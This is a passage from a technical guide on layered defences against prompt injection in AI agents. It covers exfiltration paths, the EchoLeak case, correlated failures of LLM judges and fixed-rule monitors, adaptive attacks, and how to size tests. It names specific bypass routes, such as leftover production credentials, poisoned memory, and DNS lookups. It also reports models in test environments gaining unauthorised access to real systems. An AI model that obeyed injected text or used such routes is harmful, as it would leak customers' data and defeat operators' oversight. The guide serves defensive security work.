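The first is the agent's browser, which runs outside the sandbox, as the email tool does. If the agent submitted the records through a web page, they would bypass all three controls.

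The second problem is the recipient list. The agent has to reply to customers, so the list must include them, and the attacker is a customer. The agent could put other people's records in an ordinary reply to the attacker's support email, and the list wouldn't block it. So Van hamme and colleagues' Low rating for email depends on what the developer puts on the list.

The table proposes a second control for each way out.

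| Way out | Current control | Proposed second control | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload by shell command | Sandbox without network access | Firewall on a separate device that allows only listed destinations | A listed service could pass the data on |
| Email | Recipient list | Mail server that rejects messages containing another customer's details | The agent could disguise the details |
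| Telegram image link | Link filter | Message viewer that shows plain text and loads nothing | The developer might use another device |
| Telegram ordinary link | Link filter | The same viewer, with links that don't open | The developer might copy the link by hand |
| Browser | None | No browser in support sessions, backed by the firewall | The developer must keep support sessions separate |

Each proposed control acts at a different enforcement point from the current one, and none uses a language model. They all share an administrator because the developer works alone. The developer also sometimes asks the agent to research websites, so limiting the firewall to a strict list of destinations is practical only if support email has its own machine.

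The mail server check is the weakest of these controls. It looks for names and booking numbers, so it could miss them if injected instructions told the agent to write them in another form. The record limit on the database would protect email better. It adds a second control to every route by which data could leave, and it controls a different condition, as the NRC prefers.

In the setup that Van hamme and colleagues describe, however, the agent could get around the record limit. It reaches the database through a command-line program in the shell, and a file in its workspace holds the production password. If the developer created a restricted account but left that file in place, an attacker could inject instructions to use the production password instead. The record limit is independent only if the database enforces it and the agent can't reach any other credentials while handling support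 email.

An attacker could also bypass the separate database account through the agent's long-term memory. The agent could save an instruction during a support session and follow it later, when it is working for the developer with full access. Support sessions therefore need their own memory as well as their own database account.

The sandbox also needs to change. The database program runs in the same shell, so a sandbox with no network access could cut the agent off from a database on another machine. The developer would have to allow that one connection or move database queries to a separate tool that holds the password. The separate tool is safer because the agent never handles the password.

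### Separate enforcement points on Kubernetes

Podala Narasimha's design includes backups of this kind from the start. It assumes that an attacker already controls every decision the agent makes, so defences that only make injection less likely don't count as guarantees.

In one example, an attacker writes a line into a program's log telling any agent that reads it to reduce an online shop's checkout service to zero running copies. All the agent's tool calls pass through a gateway, which refuses any request for zero copies. If the gateway is misconfigured, the server that manages the cluster refuses the change under a second rule. Podala Narasimha says the duplication is intentional. The gateway can block a request earlier and with more context, while the second rule still applies if an attacker steals a credential and bypasses the gateway.

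This pair does well on the checklist. Both controls apply fixed rules, and they act at different enforcement points. The agent has no direct network route to the managing server. Both controls also stop the same action, unlike on the booking platform, where each of several exits has only one control.

Podala Narasimha counts a separate agent that reads the log and passes on only a quoted summary as a third independent enforcement point. This is a useful precaution, but the main agent might still follow an instruction in the summary. Under the checklist, the design has two firm controls and one that depends on how a model responds to the attacker's text.

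The two firm controls also miss the same requests, because both forbid the same number of copies. Neither forbids cutting the checkout service from 50 copies to one, which could do almost as much damage. The gateway would hold that request for a person to approve, and that approval would be the only control left.

Another weakness in the sample code for the second rule is that it covers only requests made under the agents' own identities. In the full design, separate tool servers make changes to the cluster for the agents, under different identities. The description of that design says to apply the rule to both kinds of identity, but if a team copied the sample unchanged, the second control would never run on changes made the normal way, through the tool servers.

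To prevent data theft, the design keeps passwords and keys on the tool servers, where the agent can't read them, and restricts the agent's network connections. These controls also cover different conditions, but the sample network rule lets the agent look up any domain name. Schneider warns that attackers can hide data in such lookups and recommends limiting them to the domains a tool needs.

The number of controls can also depend on the version of the attack. The gateway stores a digital fingerprint of each tool's description and blocks the tool if the description changes. Schneider points out that a compromised tool can change what it does while keeping the same description, so the fingerprint stays the same. A team should count the fingerprint check as a control against attacks that change the description, but not against those that change only the tool's behavior.

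Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how often attacks get through, so the case for the design rests on its structure.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, the 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a real case in which a single email defeated several controls. Aim Security, the company that found it, reported that the attack got past three:

- a classifier meant to recognise prompt injection
- a filter that removed outside links from the assistant's answers
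- a content security policy, which limits the sites from which a browser may load content

The classifier and the link filter do poorly on the checklist. Both had to judge text that the attacker could write or influence, and both came from Microsoft. The classifier also checked what came in while the filter checked what went out, so they were not two controls on the same node.

The link filter and the content security policy both protected the step where data leaves, so by a simple count this node satisfied Schneider's rule. They also meet several of the checklist's criteria. The browser enforces the policy, so the two controls have different enforcement points, and the policy applies a fixed rule that persuasive wording can't change. The main thing they had in common was their supplier.

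Both controls still failed because the researchers found a way past each one and combined the two bypasses in a single attack. The checklist can identify when one technique is likely to defeat both controls, but it can't show that either control is strong.

None of the three controls limited what the assistant could read, so it could work on a stranger's email while it had access to the user's internal files. Schneider's check for sessions that combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out would have flagged this. If Copilot had kept internal files out of any session that contained an outsider's email, the attacker would also have had to defeat a control that didn't depend on recognising malicious text or links.

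## How often layered controls fail together

The independence checklist helps a team guess whether two controls will miss the same attacks, but not how often. Two studies from 2026 measured this overlap for controls on AI systems, using ideas software engineers developed in the 1980s.

### The joint miss rate

To measure how often two controls fail together, a team tests both on the same attacks and records a 1 for each attack a control misses and a 0 for each one it stops. The average of a control's record is its miss rate, p₁ or p₂. The product of an attack's two entries is 1 only if both controls missed it, so the average of these products is the joint miss rate.

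If the misses are unrelated, the joint miss rate is p₁p₂. Any difference from that is the covariance of the two records. The correlation r is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and a record of ones and zeros with average p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives the formula:

Joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For two controls that each miss 10%, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09r.

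| Correlation of misses (r) | Attacks that get past both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which sounds negligible, nearly doubles the number of successful attacks.

Correlation can also be low when one control is much weaker than the other, even if the weaker control misses every attack that the stronger one misses. If one control misses 50% of attacks and the other misses 10%, they can miss at most 10% together. At that maximum, the weaker control adds nothing, but r is only 0.33. Teams should therefore look at the joint miss rate as well as the correlation. Safety engineers often use another measure, the beta factor, which is the probability that a common cause disables the other channels when one fails.

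### Some attacks are hard for every control

Two controls with different code, suppliers and administrators can still miss the same attacks, because some attacks are harder to recognise than others. Suppose both controls always stop the crudest 80% of attacks, and each has a 50% chance of missing any of the harder 20%. Each control then misses 10% of attacks overall. A quarter of the hard attacks get past both, which is 5% of all attacks instead of the 1% you would get by multiplying the two miss rates. An attack that one control misses must be a hard one, so the other is more likely to miss it too, even though the controls don't influence each other.

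In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved a general version of this result for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. They define the difficulty of an input as the share of such programs that would fail on it. The probability that two randomly chosen programs both fail is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. In the example above, the square is 1% and the variance is 4%. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is unlikely, so separately written programs probably won't fail independently.

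The error from assuming that programs fail independently grows with the number of programs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, five programs vote on each output and each fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. Voting would make failures more than 100,000 times rarer if the programs failed independently, but only about 100 times rarer when some inputs are harder than others.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment.

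Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and even the worst succeeded more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the versions had failed independently. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed together.

Some of the students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of limited numerical precision. Others tested whether three points lay on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. Students at both universities made each of the shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed, so having the same teachers doesn't explain them.

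The experiment used one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some advocates of multi-version programming criticised it, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed their work. Extra versions may still improve reliability. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, note that groups of three versions, deciding by majority, were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, but some groups were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

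### Choosing controls with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that all the teams find the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller later extended it to teams required to work in different ways, such as in different programming languages. Each way of working has its own pattern of difficulty, and the covariance between the two patterns replaces the variance in the formula. If the inputs that are hard for one program tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the two programs fail together less often than independence predicts.

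Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied this model to systems that detect network intrusions. They point out that the two best detectors don't necessarily make the best pair. A hypothetical example with two equally common types of attack shows why.

| Detector | Misses, type 1 | Misses, type 2 | Misses overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| B | 4% | 20% | 12% |
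| C | 28% | 4% | 16% |

C is the worst detector on its own but the best one to pair with A. In the next table, the joint miss rate is calculated assuming that the detectors fail independently within each type of attack. The last column gives the highest joint miss rate possible with these figures without that assumption.

| Pair | Overall rates multiplied | Joint miss rate | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
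| A and B | 1.2% | 1.8% | 10% |
| A and C | 1.6% | 0.6% | 3% |

Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend measuring detectors by type of attack instead of relying on an average. With these figures, a team that knows nothing else about how the detectors overlap can be sure that adding C to A will cut misses from 10% to 3% or less, but not that adding B will help at all.

The breakdown by type also matters because attackers choose which attacks to send. If an attacker sends only type 2, the joint miss rate rises to 3.6% for A and B, but only to 0.7% for A and C.

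### Fixed rules and LLM judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap between five controls that check an agent's actions before they run. The test set has 1,119 labelled actions, including 560 attacks. One control uses 174 fixed rules to search the text of each action for patterns. The other four are LLM judges (GPT-5.5 and three Claude models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). Yang hid the human-written description of each action from the judges because it often named the threat.

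| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

Haiku alone works better than the rules alone, but pairing Haiku with Opus lets through four times as many attacks as pairing the rules with Opus. Solving the joint-miss formula for r gives about −0.02 for the rules and Opus, and 0.43 for the two judges, Haiku and Opus.

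Yang also expresses each result as a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers", which is how many independent layers with the pair's typical miss rate would let through the same share of attacks. The typical miss rate g is the geometric mean of the controls' miss rates, or √(p₁p₂) for two controls.

Equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

For the rules and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119. The logarithms are −4.38 for the joint miss rate and −2.13 for g, so the pair counts as 4.38 ÷ 2.13 = 2.06 layers. For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105, and the pair counts as 2.96 ÷ 2.25 = 1.32 layers. Two judges that missed exactly the same attacks would count as 1 layer, so the second judge adds about a third of a layer.

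The other pairs follow the same pattern. The rules combined with any one judge are equivalent to 1.80 to 2.13 independent layers, and any two judges are equivalent to 1.21 to 1.57. All four judges together are equivalent to 1.79, still less than two.

Using judges from different companies made little difference. Yang tested a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, on two of the three collections of cases in the test set. Pairs that included it were worth 1.31 to 1.43 layers, close to the 1.21 to 1.32 for pairs of Claude models. The independence checklist includes changing supplier, but this seems to achieve little if both controls are still general-purpose language models.

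Yang could not establish why the judges tend to miss the same attacks. Hard cases explain 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted misses. Disguised commands, such as encoded ones, don't appear to be the cause. They got past two judges at once less often than other attacks did, although this comparison rests on very few joint misses.

### Why accuracy alone is a poor guide

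Yang directly measured how much a control would add to a stack, because the control's own miss rate doesn't show this. Yang added the control to a group of three judges and counted the attacks it stopped that all three had missed. The table sums these counts over the four possible groups of three judges, so one attack can count more than once.

| Added control | Miss rate alone | Additional attacks stopped |
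|---|---|---|
| Rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rules plus a pack of cloud-security rules | 11.1% | 86 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| Simpler set of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rules and the fourth judge have almost the same miss rate, but the rules stopped nearly four times as many additional attacks. The cloud-security pack cut the rules' own misses by a fifth but didn't help the stack stop more attacks, because at least one judge in every group already caught the ones the pack newly blocked. The simplest pattern set missed most attacks but stopped a few that the judges let through.

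A different kind of control is therefore most useful if it is also reasonably effective. A team that wants to improve a stack should start with the attacks that get past every layer. Writing rules for attacks that the judges already stop will improve the rules' score without making the agent safer.

### When a control asks for human review

The figures also depend on how a team counts requests for human review. Each control in Yang's study could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it for review. GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 attacks for review, while no other control sent more than 17. GPT-5.5's miss rate is 1.4% if review counts as stopping the attack and 9.8% if it doesn't.

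Counting review as a success rather than a miss reversed five of Yang's conclusions, each time in GPT-5.5's favor. For example, GPT-5.5 was credited with stopping 21 attacks that the three Claude judges had missed, though for eight of these it had only asked for review. The main comparison holds under either method. When review counts as a miss, as in the table of added controls, the rules with one judge are worth 1.86 to 2.09 layers, and two judges are worth 1.22 to 1.44.

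The right method depends on what the reviewer does. If a reviewer rejects 80% of the attacks they receive, they would approve about nine of the 47. Adding the eight attacks that GPT-5.5 missed outright gives a combined miss rate of about 3%. A team could estimate its reviewer's rejection rate by slipping test attacks into the review queue. If nobody checks the queue carefully, the team should count attacks sent to review as missed.

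### Limits of the comparison

The rules had an advantage on much of Yang's test set. Yang wrote the software that contains them, and all three collections in the test set come from the same project. The developers had tuned the rules on one collection and added missing rules after seeing another, and the rules missed about 6% of the attacks in each. The rules missed 52.9% of the attacks in the third collection, which covers less familiar areas such as cloud identities and software supply chains.

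A control that misses 52.9% adds little even if it is fully independent. Paired with a judge that misses 10.5%, it would give a joint miss rate of 0.529 × 0.105 = 5.6%, slightly worse than the 5.2% for the Haiku and Opus pair. On the third collection, pairs that included the rules did better than pairs of judges in at most one of 12 comparisons. The benefit of combining different kinds of control therefore depends on keeping the rules up to date with what the agent does.

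Yang also ran the rules and the three Claude judges on 558 risky commands that another research team had collected. The rules missed 77% of them and the judges missed 60% to 73%. On these commands, the overlap between the rules' misses and a judge's misses was about halfway between the level expected under independence and complete overlap. It was still smaller than the overlap between two judges' misses.

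Even the main result doesn't prove that the rules and judges are independent. Yang detected no correlation between them, but Yang's prespecified test for independence was inconclusive. Only seven attacks got past both the rules and Opus, so the 95% confidence interval for that pair is wide, from 1.72 to 2.48 layers.

The models behind the judges can also change. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but the older Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches, and usually the only sign was in the log of which model had responded. In a repeat of the study with fixed versions, Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 attacks where Sonnet 5 had missed 95. Pairs of judges still overlapped much more than the rules did with any judge. This suggests that the contrast between rules and judges is more stable than any single miss rate, and that teams should record the model version with every test result.

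Yang's joint miss rates come from a fixed set of attacks that nobody adapted to the controls, and this is their most important limit. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matches, then search for wording that leads the judge to allow it. The rates don't measure how often such an attacker would succeed.

### Seven safeguards against jailbreaks

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, used attacks that adapt to the defence, but they tested chatbots instead of agents. They put seven safeguards around two small, older open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, and tried to make the models answer 100 harmful requests. The safeguards were:

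- a filter for improbable text
- a filter for unusual tokens
- a guard model that classifies requests and answers
- two detectors that read the chatbot's internal activity
- an added instruction that encourages the chatbot to refuse
- a method that alters copies of the prompt and takes a vote on the answers

The main attack tried different combinations of framing sentences around each request and kept those that worked best. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran it three times against each safeguard separately.

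They point out that "failing together" can refer to three different quantities, which researchers often confuse. The table gives their results for Vicuna.

| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can an attacker get the same harmful request past both safeguards, using a different prompt for each? | Attack each safeguard separately | Correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 for pairs without the guard model |
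| Does the same prompt get past both safeguards? | Give all the safeguards the same 800 prompts | Correlations of up to 1.00 |
| How often does an attacker get past the whole stack? | Attack the assembled stack | 57% of the time for the six safeguards other than the guard model |

The joint-miss formula describes a deployed pair of safeguards only when both check the same prompt. The separate attacks don't measure how often the pair fails together, because a prompt that gets past one safeguard might not get past the other.

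The safeguards are not independent, but the correlations from the separate attacks can't attribute their overlap to any particular combination of mechanisms. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the attack repeatedly on Vicuna with no safeguards, the results of pairs of runs had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded this by more than 0.026, which is well within the variation between runs. The attack succeeds more easily on some requests to Vicuna than others, and this explains about 71% of the average correlation for pairs without the guard model.

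The correlation for shared prompts was 1.00 because the improbable-text filter and one of the internal detectors blocked none of the 800 prompts. Their results were therefore identical to each other and to those of a system with no safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including an unprotected system in such tests to reveal controls that have no effect.

Combining several weak safeguards can add little protection. The attack succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguards, 65% with the best of the six alone, and 57% with all six. Multiplying the six separate success rates gives a prediction of 14%, which is too low partly because it counts Vicuna's own refusals six times. None of the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled did better than the stronger safeguard in the pair did alone.

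Alotaibi and Ahmed also made a more careful prediction by counting only the requests that got past all six safeguards in the separate attacks, but the result, 47%, was ten points too low. They attribute the gap to safeguards affecting one another when they run together. Chance may explain part of it, because an attack that depends on luck won't always succeed on the same requests. With a success rate of 74% and a correlation of 0.62 between runs, two runs against the unprotected model would both succeed on only about 67% of requests. Either way, a team can't reliably predict how well a stack of safeguards will perform by attacking each one separately.

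The guard model was the only strong safeguard, letting through 3% of the main attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a second attack, in which another language model read the chatbot's replies and rewrote the request. This second attack used about 24 prompts per request, compared with 720 for the main attack, but got past the guard model 19% of the time. It succeeded only 22% of the time with no safeguards, so the guard model gave little protection against it. A team that tested only the main attack would have greatly overestimated the guard model.

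### What a correlated control still adds

The two studies cover different threats, and Alotaibi and Ahmed didn't test prompt injection or current frontier models. But both found substantial overlap, partly explained by the difficulty of the cases. Both also indicate that a team has to test its controls together, because a control's score on its own is a poor guide to what it adds. Yang's results favour pairing a judge with fixed rules over adding a second judge. But using a different mechanism isn't enough by itself. Alotaibi and Ahmed's unusual-token filter uses no language model, yet it blocked none of the main-attack prompts that they had optimised separately for each request.

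Correlation reduces the value of a second control but usually doesn't eliminate it. When both controls check the same action, the second is useful whenever it stops something the first missed. Opus missed 59 of Yang's 560 attacks. Haiku stopped 30 of these despite the correlation, and the rules stopped 52.

How much this matters depends on the miss rate a team will accept. Schneider's example threshold for high-impact paths is 5%. If this were the only protected step on the path, two judges would fail with a miss rate just over the threshold, at 5.2%, and the rules with one judge would pass at 1.3%.

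A team also has to check the joint miss rate for each type of attack. On the booking platform, a recipient list and an LLM judge might have a low joint miss rate across all emails, but the list doesn't block replies to the attacker. For records sent in those replies, the joint miss rate is the judge's own miss rate.

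## Testing controls against attackers who adapt

A control on an attack tree is only assumed to work until someone tries to get past it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an example. An outside partner had built environments for testing the hacking skills of Claude models. These should have had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. In four cases, a model whose instructions described a simulation gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems. Trying to reach an outside address from inside each environment would probably have exposed the mistake. Afterwards, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests that it believed might have had internet access and found three incidents. It later discovered that it had missed some connected tests, including one with a fourth incident.

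### Schneider's verification method

Schneider's follow-up guide of April 2026 has six steps for replacing such assumptions with test results:

1. Start from a finished attack tree with its controls marked.
2. Choose which nodes to test.
3. For each one, write down what the control should do and what would count as a failure.
4. Attack the control directly.
5. Enter the result in the tree and check every path that depends on the control.
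6. Record how strong the evidence is, and test again when the system changes.

Besides nodes where paths meet and nodes with a single control, he recommends testing pairs of controls that are supposed to back each other up, points where one component passes its authority to another, and any control that relies on a language model. At an AND node he would test the weakest part first, because the attack is blocked if even that part holds. A team short of time might do better to start with the strongest part, since one control that holds is enough to block the attack.

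Testing a control directly means sending attacks straight to it, skipping everything earlier on the path. To test a list of permitted destinations, for example, the tester sends requests to the network filter without involving the agent. This is quick, and a good control early in the path can't hide a bad one later. But direct testing doesn't show whether a real attack would reach the control, or how memory and timing would affect the result. Schneider therefore also recommends drills along the whole path for the most serious risks.

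He grades the evidence for each node on five levels:

| Level | What the team has done |
|---|---|
| Assumed | Nothing yet |
| Design-reviewed | Examined the architecture without testing it |
| Lab-validated | Tested the control directly, and it held |
| End-to-end validated | Confirmed the result in a drill along the whole path |
| Regression-tested | Repeated the test across several versions of the system |

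Van hamme and colleagues base their Low ratings for the booking platform's exit controls on expert judgement, so the ratings would count as design-reviewed at best.

These levels don't record how good the attacker was. A control that stopped 50 old attacks from a public list and one that withstood skilled attackers for a week could both count as lab-validated. A team should therefore also record who or what attacked the control, how many tries the attacker had, the date, and the model version.

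Schneider recommends retesting important nodes after developers change the model, add a tool or rewrite a prompt template. Software such as Promptfoo can repeat the tests automatically after each change. A fixed set of tests will show that a control has got worse, but it won't find attacks that aren't in the set.

### The email path

Schneider's worked example is an office assistant that summarises email, searches internal documents and can send messages. A stranger's email contains hidden instructions that turn a request for a summary into an order to forward sensitive attachments.

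| Step | Controls |
|---|---|
| 1. The instructions survive email intake | A scan for text that looks like instructions |
| 2. The agent retrieves the text | Labels that record where text came from, and a filter that uses them |
| 3. The agent's plan shifts to the attacker's goal | A planning check that compares the plan with the assigned task |
| 4. The agent opens files | A rule that a summary task may not use the file tool |
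| 5. The agent emails the data to an outsider | A list of permitted destinations, and a person's approval |

Only the last of the path's five steps has two controls that might back each other up, so the other four fail the two-control rule. The filter in step 2 depends on the labels, which means that together they count as one control.

Schneider picks steps 2, 3 and 5 for testing. Step 2 matters because text from poisoned documents and compromised tools would also pass through it. The planning check in step 3 probably relies on a language model, so the team needs to measure how often it misses attacks. In step 5, the team has to find out whether the destination list and the approval catch different failures.

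He then supposes that the planning check misses 15% of attacks and that the approval screen shows only the proposed action, not the reasoning behind it. A reviewer would see a request to send an email and have little reason to refuse. Schneider concludes that an attacker has a workable route to the data, because the destination list and the approval probably can't make up for what the planning check misses.

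How much the later controls must stop depends on the miss rate the organisation tolerates, which is a policy choice. In his example, the miss rate on a high-impact path must be under 5%, so the later controls have to stop more than two-thirds of the attacks that get past the planning check. For a medium-impact path with a tolerance of 15%, they need to stop almost none.

Schneider's conclusion leaves out step 4. If the assistant can't use the file tool during a summary, it can't fetch the attachments that way, even if the planning check misses something. The rule wouldn't protect documents that the search had already returned to the model, but it is fixed and quick to test, so it belongs on the list.

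### How many trials a test needs

A language model's responses vary, so passing a test once is weak evidence that a control works. Schneider asks teams to report a confidence interval with every miss rate, but he doesn't give the formulas.

If a control misses nothing in n trials, the highest true miss rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is:

Highest miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

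For 50 trials this is 5.8%. A control that misses 5.8% of attacks would still have a 5% chance of stopping all 50, so it takes 59 clean trials, not 50, to show that a control meets a 5% tolerance.

When a control does miss some attacks, the team can estimate the number of trials it needs from the expected miss rate p and the margin of error it will accept:

Trials = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ margin²

To measure a miss rate of about 15% to within 5 percentage points, the team needs about 196 trials (3.84 × 0.1275 ÷ 0.0025). Schneider suggests 30 to 50 trials for a low-impact node. With that many trials, a measured miss rate of 15% has a margin of 10 to 13 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from a few per cent to over a quarter.

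| Goal, at 95% confidence | Trials |
|---|---|
| Show a miss rate under 15%, with no misses | 19 |
| Show a miss rate under 5%, with no misses | 59 |
| Measure a rate near 15% to within 5 points | 196 |
| Show a joint miss rate under 1%, with no misses | 299 |
| Show a joint miss rate under 1%, with one miss | 473 |

A pair of controls that meets the 1% limit can still easily fail the 299-trial test. If the two controls together miss 0.5% of attacks, half the permitted rate, they have only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a miss. To show a miss rate under 1%, a team should plan for many more trials or build controls that miss far fewer than 1% of attacks.

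The formulas assume that every trial is a separate draw from the attacks the team cares about. A tester who rewords one email 299 times learns little about how the controls handle other emails. Repetition is also pointless for a deterministic control such as a recipient list, so the team should instead try each kind of message and each route once, including replies to a customer.

Scoring mistakes matter most when the miss rate is low. Suppose two controls together miss 1% of attacks, and the language model scoring the test mistakes 2% of the blocked attacks for successes. The measured miss rate will be about 3%. Schneider recommends having people check a sample of the scores. A team testing an agent can often avoid the problem by checking what the agent did. Kurakin and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent called the right tool with almost exactly the right details.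 The booking platform's developer could put invented customers in a test database and check whether their records reach an outside test account.

### Testing controls together

The 2026 correlation studies show that two controls' separate miss rates don't reliably predict how often both miss the same attack, so the team has to test both controls on the same attacks. These should include attacks that the earlier control blocks. If the earlier control misses 15% of 200 attacks and the team tests the later one only on those, the later one gets about 30 trials. That is enough to estimate how often the pair fails, but not how well the later control would work alone if the earlier one were switched off.

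The complete system then needs its own test, because a control can change how other parts of the system behave. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, for example, has safeguards that pass some requests to a fallback model. Every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on that fallback, according to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), so a team that tested only the main model would have missed them all.

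### Defences that stopped only the old attacks

All these calculations treat attacks as a fixed population, but an adaptive attacker changes the attack until it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with adaptive attacks. For most of the defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. One defence, MetaSecAlign, let through 2% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but 96% of the adaptive ones.

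Human attackers did even better than automated ones. More than 500 people took part in an online competition, and together they beat the defences in every scenario. In a subset where the researchers could compare the two, an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the people collectively succeeded every time. Attackers have also defeated layered safeguard pipelines stage by stage, and Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined.

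These results are close to worst-case because the researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and, in some tests, detailed knowledge of the defence. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker much less to work with. Their automated attacker isn't told which defence it faces, receives only whether an attack succeeded as feedback, and gets six rounds of revision. They tested ten defences for agents. The table shows results for four of them on an agent that runs on GPT-4o-mini, a small older model.

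| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters what the agent reads | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filters what the agent reads | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filters what the agent reads | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts what the agent does | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard's perfect score against the fixed attack is almost no guide to how well it stops an attacker who can revise. Its miss rate against adaptive attacks also depends on the attacker. Nasr and colleagues got past PIGuard 71% of the time, compared with 28% here, but they used a different model and different tasks, and their attacker could see the detector's confidence score. A miss rate therefore measures a control against a particular attacker, and keeping a detector's scores private denies the attacker useful feedback.

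A low attack success rate may also be due to the model rather than the defence. With no defence at all, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, so any filter added to that agent would have looked highly effective.

Ma and colleagues also sorted user requests by how much they left open. Some requests state the action and every detail, such as a change to a given address. Others leave a detail to be looked up, such as the amount on a bill. The most open requests leave the action to outside content, such as a request to do everything on an online to-do list. On GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks got past the three filters in 46% to 54% of cases with the most open requests. They got past PIGuard in 54.2% of these cases, compared with 17.3% for fully specified requests. When a user asks the agent to do whatever a document says, an attacker's text can look like an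 ordinary part of the document.

A filter on the booking platform's incoming email would be operating where filters do worst, because "Deal with today's support emails" is about as open-ended as a request can be.

### Current models

The newest models resist attacks far better than the ones in those tests, but how much better depends on the attacker. Kurakin and colleagues ran 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model in their study, and changed only the model that searched for attacks.

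| Attacking model | Tries allowed | Scenarios resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 150 | 100 of 100 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 100 of 100 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 150 | 100 of 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 87 of 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 66 of 100 |

No failures in 100 scenarios would normally suggest a true failure rate of 3% or less. The stronger attacker succeeded in 13% of scenarios with the same number of tries and 34% with about twice as many. The 3% limit was correct for the weaker attackers, but it didn't apply to the stronger one because the test had left it out. Teams should repeat their tests when better attacking models appear, even if their own system hasn't changed.

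The leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did much worse. Against the strongest attacker, Kimi K3 resisted 5 of the 100 scenarios within 150 tries, and GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash resisted 1 each. A team that builds an agent on one of these models should assume that a determined attacker can redirect it.

The researchers ran only one test with Google's external protections on, a smaller test of Gemini 3.6 Flash. Their attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios with 25 tries at each, and an existing public attack tool succeeded in 2.

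Developers' own reports also show that results depend on the test. VentureBeat compared results from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly have succeeded well before the 200th. In some cases, every attempt evidently failed, so the simple calculation for repeated attacks can overstate the risk.

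The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on the later Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what the model will face, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These are large improvements, but in the AgentDojo tests, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within three tries 7.5% of the time when they aimed for a result close to the user's request.

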